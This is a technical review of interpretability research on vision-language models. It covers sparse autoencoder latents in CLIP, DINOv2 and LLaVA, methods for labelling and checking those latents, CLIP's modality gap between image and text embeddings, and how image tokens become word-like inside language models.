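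Average scores were also higher at layer 22 (0.14 to 0.23) than at layer 11 (0.03 to 0.06). This could mean that later layers separate concepts better, but latents also score higher when the images that activate them look alike overall. A latent that responds only to stripes might be active on images of zebras, shirts and flags, and score badly because those images otherwise differ.

Stricter sparsity raised the scores but made the SAE's reconstructions less accurate. With one active latent per picture, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31.3% of the variance. With 50, the average score was 0.07 and the SAE explained 74.9%.

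To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk the 16 images that most activated one unit next to the 16 for another. The workers chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each of 1,000 such pairs, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90% for the largest differences. So the score is a reasonable measure of whether a unit's top images look alike to people. The workers did not have to name the concept, and the study did not cover images that activate a unit only moderately.

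### Changing one latent changes LLaVA's answer

Pach and colleagues then placed a patch-level SAE between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA-1.5. The SAE had 64 times as many latents as the patch vector has dimensions. They set one latent to a chosen value $\alpha$ on every patch and left the others alone. The SAE's decoder turned the result back into patch vectors, which went through the projector to Vicuna. They did not change CLIP or Vicuna.

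In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a latent they had labelled "pencil", the poem began to mention attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They also set latents to negative values. As they lowered a knife latent for a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but still mentioned the strawberries and the board.

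In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word while setting each of 1,000 latents to 100, one at a time. They used CLIP to compare each answer with the 16 images that most activated the latent. On the white image, the average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of ImageNet photographs and class names averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283. A second test with 10 latents and 1,000 ordinary photographs gave a similar rise, from 0.211 to 0.263.

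This is good evidence that many latents affect what the language model writes. It's weaker evidence that images and text share features, because the intervention happens before the projector, in vectors that carry only image information. Pasting a pencil into the photograph would presumably also make LLaVA write about pencils.

### How researchers name a visual latent

Pach and colleagues named the pencil latent by looking at the images that activated it most strongly. This is the simplest way to label a latent, but it is slow, and the images often fit several labels. If a latent's top images all show border collies running across grass, the latent could represent dogs, border collies, black-and-white fur, running or grass. A researcher would need pictures that separate these possibilities, such as a sleeping collie, a running greyhound and a black-and-white cow.

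It is usually harder to tell what an image latent responds to than a text latent. A text latent is active on particular tokens, and "collie" and "running" are different tokens, whereas a dog's breed, fur and movement occupy the same patches of a photograph. An automatic labeller also has to turn the pictures into words before it can describe what they have in common, and this can lose the relevant detail.

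Several methods match units to words automatically. According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), Network Dissection compares where a neuron is active with the outlines of objects that people have labelled, so it can only find labelled concepts. CLIP-Dissect is also limited to a list of concepts, but it uses a vision-language model to score how well each one fits the neuron's activations, so it doesn't need labelled images. MILAN searches for a free-form description of the image regions where the neuron is active. If the SAE was trained on CLIP's final image vector, researchers can also look for the caption whose text vector is closest to the latent's decoder direction, much as Gandelsman and colleagues did for attention heads. The nearest caption may still be a poor label, because CLIP can represent the same concept in different directions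 for images and text.

Chiaburu and colleagues developed a method for labelling latents and testing the labels. They divide an image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA-1.5 writes a caption for each square. A language model, Gemma, receives the captions from five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the latent's activation on each square, and proposes a label. To test the label, Gemma receives captions from five other strongly activating images and five random images, and uses the label to predict the latent's activation on each square. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

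A label can do well on this test and still be incomplete. Gemma described one latent, in an SAE trained on DINOv2 vectors of bird photographs, as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the true activations. But among the squares it used to write that label, a patch of cloudy sky had an activation of 6 out of 10, the same as a leaf and higher than a grassy field.

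The captions limit what the method can find. Chiaburu and colleagues told LLaVA to describe only textures, shapes and colours, and a square cut from a photograph may show just part of an object. The method is therefore unlikely to produce a label such as "running". They found that most of the words in the labels were generic.

Chiaburu and colleagues ran a small human check in which sixteen people labelled two latents and predicted activations on 20 images. After they excluded six images on which the latent was inactive, people's and Gemma's scores on each image had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma did better than the average person on both latents. A stronger result is that shuffling the captions between squares reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma's predictions depend on what the squares show.

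### Do measures of interpretability agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues used their method to evaluate three types of SAE on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP (a CLIP-type model with a different training loss) and an ordinary vision transformer. They used three image datasets, which gave 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. One type of SAE, matching pursuit, chooses latents one at a time. At each step, it picks the direction that best fits the unexplained part of the vector, then subtracts that direction's contribution.

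| SAE type | Share of latents active | Average label score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | about 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Top-K | about 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

All 27 explained at least 89% of the variance, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee latents that were easy to label. The label scores also did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with measures such as sparsity and overlap between decoder directions. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to show that a latent is interpretable.

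The conclusion is sensible, but the poor labels are only weak evidence against sparse SAEs, because the SAEs in this experiment were dense. Each had 12,288 latents. To reconstruct a vector of 384 or 768 numbers, the ReLU versions used roughly 6,100 latents at a time and the Top-K versions about 2,500, compared with about 20 in Pach and colleagues' SAEs.

The disagreement with the monosemanticity score may also come from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues give the version that divides by the number of pairs, which lowers the score of any latent that is active on few images. In every combination of encoder and dataset, the ReLU SAE had the highest monosemanticity score and matching pursuit the lowest, the same order as their densities. The scores Chiaburu and colleagues report, all below 0.11, are therefore not comparable with those of Pach and colleagues.

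### Checking latents against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 using image datasets in which people had already labelled attributes or objects. They matched latents with the labelled concepts, then changed particular attributes to see whether the matched latents responded accordingly. For example, a latent that represents a bird's red wings should respond to a change in the wings' colour but not to a change in the background.

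Klotz and colleagues found that making an SAE wider can reduce this agreement. Pach and colleagues also found that the average monosemanticity score fell once the SAE became very wide, although the best latents kept improving. A researcher who needs one good latent for a particular concept might still prefer a wide SAE, but a smaller share of its latents will probably be useful.

Annotations cover only the concepts someone thought to label. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tried to test whether corresponding latents in two separately trained SAEs would get the same name, but could name too few latents from object annotations to tell.

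### Training the SAE again from a different seed

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If a latent represents something the encoder uses, an SAE trained from another seed should contain a latent that represents the same thing. Li trained five SAEs on the same activations in each of several settings, then matched the latents of different SAEs one to one so that their decoder directions were as similar as possible overall.

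Li then ablated a latent by subtracting its contribution from every vector in the layer, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Ablating the counterpart gave a second change, $\delta'$. The error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums taken over 500 images that Li had not used for training. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the first. There were 2,560 pairs in each setting.

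| Encoder and layer | Latents | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 40.5% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 69.9% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% |

Li developed the test on the second of these settings, so the other three provide better evidence. Repeating the measurement on new images gave almost the same results. When Li randomly reassigned the counterparts among the latents, no pair passed the test.

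Two latents can have the same direction and still fail, because they may be active on different patches. Before the later layers process the change, the error between two latents' contributions equals

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the strengths are equal, but $\rho$ is 0.8, the error is 0.4, well above the limit. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching decoder and encoder directions failed the test.

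Some latents might fail because the other SAE has split the same concept into several latents. Li allowed for this by fitting a weighted combination of all the other SAE's latents to each one. This raised the number of passing pairs at layer 6 only from 304 to 345. The gains elsewhere were similarly small, so splitting doesn't explain most failures.

Even fewer latents passed against all four other SAEs: 50 of 640 at layer 6 of DINOv2, 211 for SigLIP and 368 for the narrower SAE at layer 11. A label for a single latent may therefore describe one training run more than the encoder. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and more data might make the latents more consistent. Halving the width made a large difference at layer 11, which is another reason to be cautious about very wide SAEs.

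### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

An SAE could also score well because of how the test works. One way to check is to fix part of the SAE at random values and run the same test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for several SAE designs, using three baselines with random directions or random activation patterns.

| Test | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
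|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to predict a label, and causal editing tests whether changing latents has the intended effect. Random baselines came close to trained SAEs on sparse probing and did slightly better on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

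Li tried a similar control on image encoders by training SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. These SAEs left 11% to 19% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5% to 11% for fully trained ones, but used two to five times as many active latents. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well without learning any decoder directions. But when Li looked for counterparts of trained latents in these SAEs, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed the ablation test.

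These results are compatible. An SAE with random directions may produce latents that look interpretable, but it doesn't reproduce the effects that separately trained SAEs share. Li's control also doesn't measure whether the random latents would look meaningful to a person. Pach and colleagues compared their latents with raw neurons, which are probably an easier baseline to beat, given how their score treats raw neurons. Comparing the latents with those of random-direction SAEs would better test how much of the high monosemanticity scores comes from what the SAE learned and how much from sparsity alone.

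## Image and text embeddings in CLIP: same concept, different directions

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) described so far learned from images alone. CLIP's two encoders produce vectors in the same space, so researchers can also train one SAE on both images and captions, then check whether a photograph of a baseball game and a caption about one activate the same latent. Matching images and captions usually don't activate the same latent, and one likely reason is the modality gap between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors.

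### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the modality gap as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector of its caption. On 5,000 pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, $\Delta$ had a length of 0.82 in CLIP. That is large, because two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences had similar gaps.

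Part of the gap exists before training. The vectors from a single encoder occupy a narrow cone. In CLIP, the average cosine between the vectors of two different inputs was 0.47 for the image transformer and 0.51 for the text transformer. In a ResNet with random weights it was 0.99. Liang and colleagues attribute the cone to the nonlinear functions between layers, because random networks without them showed little of the effect. When they initialised the same network 25 times and gave it the same data, each version produced a different cone, so two encoders start out apart even if they process identical inputs.

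CLIP's training doesn't close this gap. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other in steps, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the contrastive loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss, and fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 closed the gap or made it much smaller.

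A simplified calculation shows why temperature matters. Suppose every image vector has the value $a$ on one axis and every text vector has $-a$. The remaining coordinates have to shrink to keep each vector at length 1, so a pair whose cosine would otherwise be $c$ now has the cosine

$$-a^2+(1-a^2)\,c$$

The constant $-a^2$ doesn't affect the loss, but the factor $1-a^2$ shrinks all differences between cosines. This makes CLIP less confident, as raising the temperature would. A gap of 0.82 corresponds to $a = 0.41$ and a factor of 0.83.

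The gap between image and text embeddings lowers CLIP's confidence, which helps when CLIP ranks captions wrongly. For an image with two candidate captions whose cosines differ by 0.05, at a temperature of 0.01, the gap reduces the loss from 5.0 to 4.2 if the wrong caption is closer, but raises it only from 0.007 to 0.015 if the right one is. The gap therefore lowers the average loss unless CLIP gets more than about 95 rankings right for every one it gets wrong. At a temperature of 0.1, that threshold is only 1.6 to one. Liang and colleagues found the same dependence on errors in a simulation with six image–text pairs. A gap lowered the loss when two of the images were each closer to the other's caption, but not after the researchers corrected those two pairs.

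They also trained two small CLIP models from scratch on COCO. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which cut the gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. Both the starting position and the loss therefore contribute to the gap, at least in a small run with 64 pairs per batch.

### Other explanations of the gap

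*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more to the loss. In a simulation that removed the separate starting cones and the other causes proposed at the time, a gap remained at the end of training. The paper therefore suggests calling it a "contrastive gap", since the loss can produce one without any difference between pictures and words.

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) instead attributes the gap to an imbalance of information. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" leaves out the dog's colour, the weather and the fence. The image encoder has no information about which details a caption will mention, so even a perfectly trained model could not give every image the same embedding as its caption. The paper also associates the gap with less confident predictions, which fits the calculation above, and finds that only a few dimensions account for most of the gap.

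These explanations are compatible. Incomplete captions make some wrong rankings unavoidable, wrong rankings make a gap useful at low temperatures, and the initial cones mean that training starts with a gap. It is less clear which matters most in a full-sized CLIP model. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), most studies of the question tested their hypotheses on only a small number of pairs.

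A smaller gap is not always better. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's vectors to change the size of the gap. Narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%, while widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8%. *Decipher the Modality Gap* also notes that narrowing the gap in a trained model can lower performance.

### Most latents respond to one modality

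The gap is a difference between averages, so it doesn't show whether CLIP represents individual concepts differently in images and text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked at this by training SAEs on a mixture of image and text vectors from COCO. They studied CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, a model that also learns by generating its inputs piece by piece. For each latent, they computed a modality score:

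$$\frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images}+\text{average activation on text}}$$

A latent with averages of 0.30 on images and 0.01 on text has a score of 0.97. A score near 0.5 means the latent is about equally active on both.

In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some latents scored around 0.5, but they were rarely active, and almost all of the activation came from latents that respond only to images or only to text. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of the activation. This tendency to use different latents for the same concept in images and text is called the modality split.

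Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, describe most latents in CLIP as cross-modal, largely because of how they define the term. They computed a similar score and counted a latent as cross-modal if its score was within one standard deviation of the average. If half the latents scored 0.02 and the other half 0.98, the average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.48. No latent would be further than one standard deviation from the average, so all of them would count as cross-modal, even though each responds almost entirely to one modality.

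A latent's category has some connection to its effect. In photographs of people, switching off the image-dominant latents lowered the probability of the original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.815 for random latents and 0.828 for text-dominant ones.

### Links between single-modality latents

CLIP can match pictures to captions, so the latents for images and text must be related somehow. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a bridge score. For an image latent $i$ and a text latent $j$, it is

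$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

The left-hand factor averages the product of the two latents' activations over matching image–caption pairs, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder directions. The score is high when the latents are active on the same pairs and have similar decoder directions. An image latent for surfboards had strong links to a group of text latents for related descriptions. However, two very common latents can score highly just because both are active often.

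Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether the directions themselves separate images from text. They measured how far each vector extends along a latent's direction and tried to identify the vector's modality from that number. For many latents, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the modalities. For the most active latents, accuracy was often close to 100%.

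A latent can have such a neutral direction and still respond only to images, because the SAE keeps only the strongest latents for each input. Suppose it keeps two, and a sports latent has a strength of 0.3 on both a photograph and its caption. The SAE keeps the sports latent for the photograph if the strongest other latents there have strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, but drops it for the caption if the strongest others there have strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. Part of the modality split may therefore come from the SAE rather than CLIP.

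This suggests shared meaning but isn't conclusive. A direction for yaks could fail to separate images from text because most images and captions have nothing to do with yaks. The embeddings of captions that do mention yaks might still point in a different direction from those of yak images.

### One direction for images, another for text

Lee and colleagues propose that CLIP often represents the same concept in different directions. In their model, the vectors of an image and its caption are

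$$u=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad v=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $\phi_i$ is its direction in images and $\psi_i$ is its direction in text. The strengths are the same for both vectors, and most are zero. Methods that force a concept to use one latent implicitly assume that $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are equal.

Lee and colleagues estimated the directions using the separate image and text SAEs described earlier, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so they matched latents between the two SAEs by computing the correlation between every image latent and every text latent over image–caption pairs.

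The baseball pair had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42. Another pair of latents, for policemen, had a distance of 0.50, which is an angle of 60 degrees. The pattern was similar in CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, in both base and large sizes. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have more similar directions, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances were centred above zero.

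These distances may include some error from the SAEs. When Papadimitriou and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different seeds, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.92 for the 512 most active latents, but only 0.16 for all 4,096. So random variation is unlikely to explain a cosine of 0.58 for a common concept, though it might for a rare one. The two studies used different SAEs, so this is only a rough comparison. It would be better to train two SAEs on image vectors, match their latents by correlation in the same way and measure the distances between them.

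Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions differ because training aligns common concepts better than rare ones. The contrastive loss increases the similarity of matching image-text pairs, and a concept that rarely appears contributes little to that similarity.

### The cost of sharing a latent

If a concept has two directions, an ordinary SAE can lower its reconstruction loss by using two latents for it. Lee and colleagues show this for a simplified SAE that activates one latent at a time. When concepts are rare enough, inputs with several concepts hardly affect the loss, so it depends mainly on how well the SAE reconstructs single directions. A latent can reconstruct $\phi_i$ exactly only if it points the same way as $\phi_i$, and then it cannot also reconstruct a different $\psi_i$ exactly. Since $n$ concepts have up to $2n$ directions, an SAE with at least $2n$ latents has the lowest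 reconstruction loss when each direction has its own latent.

Using one latent for both directions makes the reconstruction worse. The best compromise is the direction halfway between them. If $\rho$ is the cosine between $\phi$ and $\psi$, then

$$w=\frac{\phi+\psi}{\|\phi+\psi\|},\qquad (w\cdot\phi)^2=\frac{(1+\rho)^2}{2+2\rho}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The baseball directions have $\rho = 0.58$, so the shared latent keeps $(1+0.58)/2 = 79\%$ of each unit vector's squared length and loses 21%. It loses 25% for the policeman directions. An SAE with too few latents has to merge directions, and it tends to merge those with the smallest angles between them, which may belong to different concepts.

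### Ways to align the latents

One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that encourages an image and its caption to use the same latents. Lee and colleagues analyse two such losses. Let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the activations of latent $j$ on the image and on the caption. The group-sparse loss adds

$$\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{p_j^2+q_j^2}$$

The sum is 2 if the image and caption each activate a different latent at strength 1, but 1.41 if they both activate the same one at that strength. The Iso-Energy loss instead subtracts $\lambda\sum_j p_j q_j$, which is zero unless the image and caption share a latent.

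Lee and colleagues derive how large the weight $\lambda$ must be for a shared latent to give a lower total loss than separate ones. For a single concept with strength 1 and the baseball directions, the Iso-Energy loss merges the latents once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.53. The group-sparse loss merges them when $\lambda$ is between about 0.57 and 1.26, and turns both latents off above that range. With either method, the shared latent therefore comes with the 21% loss.

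Lee and colleagues avoid this drawback by training separate SAEs and matching the latents afterwards. They pair each image latent with one text latent to maximize the total correlation, then renumber the text latents to match, without changing any directions.

They compared these methods on a small CLIP model, using 2.8 million captioned images for training and the same total number of SAE parameters for each method. In the table, recall is the percentage of COCO images whose right caption ranks first, or of captions whose right image ranks first, when the ranking uses only SAE latents. The last column is accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from class names.

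| Method | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Image-to-text recall | Text-to-image recall | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching the latents afterwards gave more than twice the recall of any shared SAE. It hardly improved reconstruction over the plain shared SAE, as the theory predicts, because a shared SAE with enough latents can already use separate ones for images and text. The group-sparse loss raised the error by 17%. Merged directions may explain some of this increase, but the penalty also shrinks activations in general.

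The advantage is less consistent in other settings. With a large OpenCLIP model, separate SAEs had an image-to-text recall of 27.4%, compared with 27.1% for the Iso-Energy loss. The separate SAEs had an ImageNet accuracy of 42.4%, while the plain shared SAE reached 50.9% and the group-sparse loss 53.9%. All three are well below the 75.25% that Gandelsman and colleagues measured for a CLIP model of the same size without an SAE. One-to-one matching may also be too restrictive if one image latent corresponds to several text latents, as the surfboard example suggests.

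Lee and colleagues also tested steering on the 80 object categories in COCO. For each object, they found the text latent that best distinguished captions mentioning the object from other captions, and took the decoder direction of the matching image latent. They added this direction to the vectors of 100 images without the object, then retrieved the images with the most similar vectors. Steering with the matched SAEs retrieved images of the target object more reliably than steering with the methods that use alignment losses. This shows that a text latent can identify a useful image direction. They steered only with image directions, so the test doesn't show whether text directions would also work on images.

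### Shared concept sets and structured SAEs

A model can also use one set of latents for both modalities without forcing them to share directions. VL-SAE, for example, represents images and text through a shared set of sparse concepts. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared sparse encoder with a separate decoder for each modality. A baseball latent could then have one direction for images and another for text, which avoids the 21% loss. Sharing an encoder doesn't guarantee that a latent has the same meaning in both modalities, so *SAVERA* adds training losses that make each latent's activation on images correlate with its activation on the matching captions.

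Shen and colleagues used this to connect two models trained separately, the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna. Their system's captions scored 0.562 on the CIDEr measure, against 0.511 for the next best connector they tested. It also correctly answered about 83% of questions about whether an object was present, against 74%. But the system includes another component that reuses the original image vectors, so these results don't measure how much the shared latents contribute. They also can't be compared directly with Lee and colleagues' retrieval and steering tests.

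Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, try to clean up how a shared SAE represents images. They trained their SAE inside Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model. In an ordinary SAE, a latent for a park bench might also be active on the grass around it. To address this, they group neighbouring image patches that attend to each other and add two penalties to the training. One encourages the patches in a group to use the same latents, and the other encourages different groups to use different latents.

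At layer 15, this raised the overlap between latents and the image regions they describe from 0.516 to 0.594 (1 is perfect), while the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance. The effect on text was smaller, since the penalties apply only to image patches. At layer 5, the share of latents whose image and text descriptions agreed rose by 4.3%. A language model judged this agreement from written summaries, so the result is evidence that the latents activate similarly in images and text, but does not show that their directions or effects are similar.

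### Is the difference only an offset?

The different directions that Lee and colleagues found might just be another consequence of the modality gap. Suppose baseball has the same direction $c$ in images and text, but the image latent also includes some of the constant offset between the modalities, $+t g$, and the text latent includes $-t g$. If $c$ and $g$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine between the two latents' directions is

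$$\frac{1-t^2}{1+t^2}$$

With $t = 0.52$, this is about 0.58, the value measured for baseball. An offset about half as large as the concept could therefore produce the whole difference, and subtracting each modality's average would remove it.

Lee and colleagues prove that a modality gap implies that at least one concept has different image and text directions, but their model has no constant offset. Adding a different constant to image vectors than to text vectors could create a gap even if $\phi_i = \psi_i$ for every concept. The proof also assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, which is unlikely because captions leave things out.

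An offset may not be the whole explanation. Papadimitriou and colleagues used SAEs with bias terms, which can absorb each modality's average, so the latents may contain little of the offset. Many of the directions they found are also nearly perpendicular to the difference between modalities, so subtracting the averages would hardly change them. But the most active latents often lie close to that difference, so an offset may explain more for some concepts than for others. Studies of refusal in multimodal language models have also found an image-specific offset.

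Other methods correct the mismatch without separating its causes. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned rotation to the text vectors for named concepts, then describes images as mixtures of the rotated vectors. The rotation preserves the angles between concepts, but it can compensate for both an offset and a change in direction shared by all concepts.

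Researchers could test this directly, without an SAE, by subtracting the average vector of all photographs from the average vector of baseball photographs, doing the same for captions, and comparing the two resulting directions. If their cosine were close to 1, the difference would be mostly an offset. Lee and colleagues do not report a comparison with the averages subtracted, so their results don't show whether it is.

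## How image tokens come to resemble word representations inside a language model

Unlike CLIP's training, the training of a multimodal language model doesn't directly reward similar vectors for matching images and captions. Yet the model can describe pictures after researchers train little more than a projector. To explain this, researchers examine image tokens layer by layer and look for where they start to resemble word vectors.

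### One matrix between two frozen models

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used a single matrix to connect image encoders to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They trained the matrix on captioning and kept the encoders and GPT-J frozen. They expected this to work only if the image and language models already organised concepts in similar ways.

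Their encoders differed in how much language their training included. The caption score in the table is CIDEr, which rewards informative words that also appear in human captions.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score (COCO) | Animal named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | full captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NFRN50 | category names | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 13% |
| NFRN50 with random weights | none | 4.8 | 0.4% |

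The CLIP version also beat a system that trained the image encoder and parts of the language model as well, which scored 47.5.

BEIT learned by predicting hidden parts of images. With BEIT, GPT-J usually named the wrong animal, but it tended to choose a similar one. On average, an animal shared 62% of its listed properties, such as claws or stripes, with the animal GPT-J most often mistook it for. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT conveys how things look, but not the categories that words name. Using a version of BEIT that had also learned to classify photographs raised the caption score from 22.3 to 51.0, which supports this explanation.

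The captions show that GPT-J can use the projected vectors, but not that those vectors resemble words. The matrix for CLIP has about 12.6 million adjustable numbers, and training could produce vectors that lead to the right caption without being close to any word. GPT-J may also fill in details by itself. If it recognises a beach, it might mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text. On a question-answering test with four worked examples, the CLIP version answered 40.3% of questions correctly, compared with 37.0% for GPT-J without any image.

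### Neurons that turn image content into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the BEIT version of this system. This version is useful to study because BEIT had processed only images and GPT-J only text.

They first checked whether the projector already translates images into words. For each image token, they found the five words in GPT-J's input vocabulary with the closest vectors, and used CLIP to score how well those words fit the picture. The average score was 19.17, about the same as for words close to random vectors (19.22) and well below the score for nouns from human captions (27.89). For a photograph of a snowboarder, one image token was closest to "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged".

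They then looked for neurons in GPT-J's MLP layers that contribute to the caption. For a neuron with value $Z$ at an image token and a caption word $c$ with score $y_c$, they estimated the contribution as

$$g = Z\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z}$$

A neuron's estimated contribution to a word is large when the neuron is strongly active and a small change in its value would change the word's score a lot. An active neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, so Schwettmann and colleagues could multiply that direction by GPT-J's output matrix to find which words it makes more likely. For example, one neuron in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

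Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. About half promoted recognisable English words. The best-fitting of these words scored 23.4 for the correct image, compared with 21.7 when the researchers paired neurons with the wrong images. The neurons were also more active on the relevant object than random neurons from the same layers were.

The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on a caption word's probability. Ablating up to 6,400 of the top neurons, about 1.4% of all MLP neurons, reduced that probability by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. Some of this difference is expected, because the top neurons were chosen for their effect on the word. Stronger evidence is that many of them also promote related words and respond to the relevant part of the image.

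Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation from image to text happens inside the language model, not in the projector. But they compared image tokens only with the input vocabulary, and a vector can carry a word's meaning without being close to that word's input vector.

### Do separately trained models converge?

One possible reason a projector can be so simple is that image models and language models learn similar structures independently. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as models grow, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways, because they are all modelling the same world. A common test uses $n$ images with captions:

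$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N^{\text{image}}_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ images closest to image $i$ in the vision model, and $N^{\text{text}}_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ captions closest to image $i$'s caption in the language model. The score is 1 if the neighbours are the same in both models for every image.

If all the distances matched exactly, one set of vectors would be a rotated, shifted or mirrored copy of the other. A linear projector (with a constant added) could then convert between them perfectly. Having the same neighbours is a weaker condition, because a curved distortion of the space can leave every point's neighbours unchanged.

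*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis and reports that the shared structure reflects fine distinctions that people also make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) casts doubt on it, reporting that agreement on a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours falls as the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions. Agreement stays stable if the number of neighbours is kept at 1% of the collection. The ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph might just be other animals in a collection of 1,024, but in a collection of a million they would have to be dogs in nearly the same pose and setting. So the models' representations seem to match more on broad categories than on details.

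The same paper reports that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models is weaker among newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the link persists if the captions are clean and informative enough. It also finds that agreement between an image model and a language model is still far below agreement between two models of the same modality.

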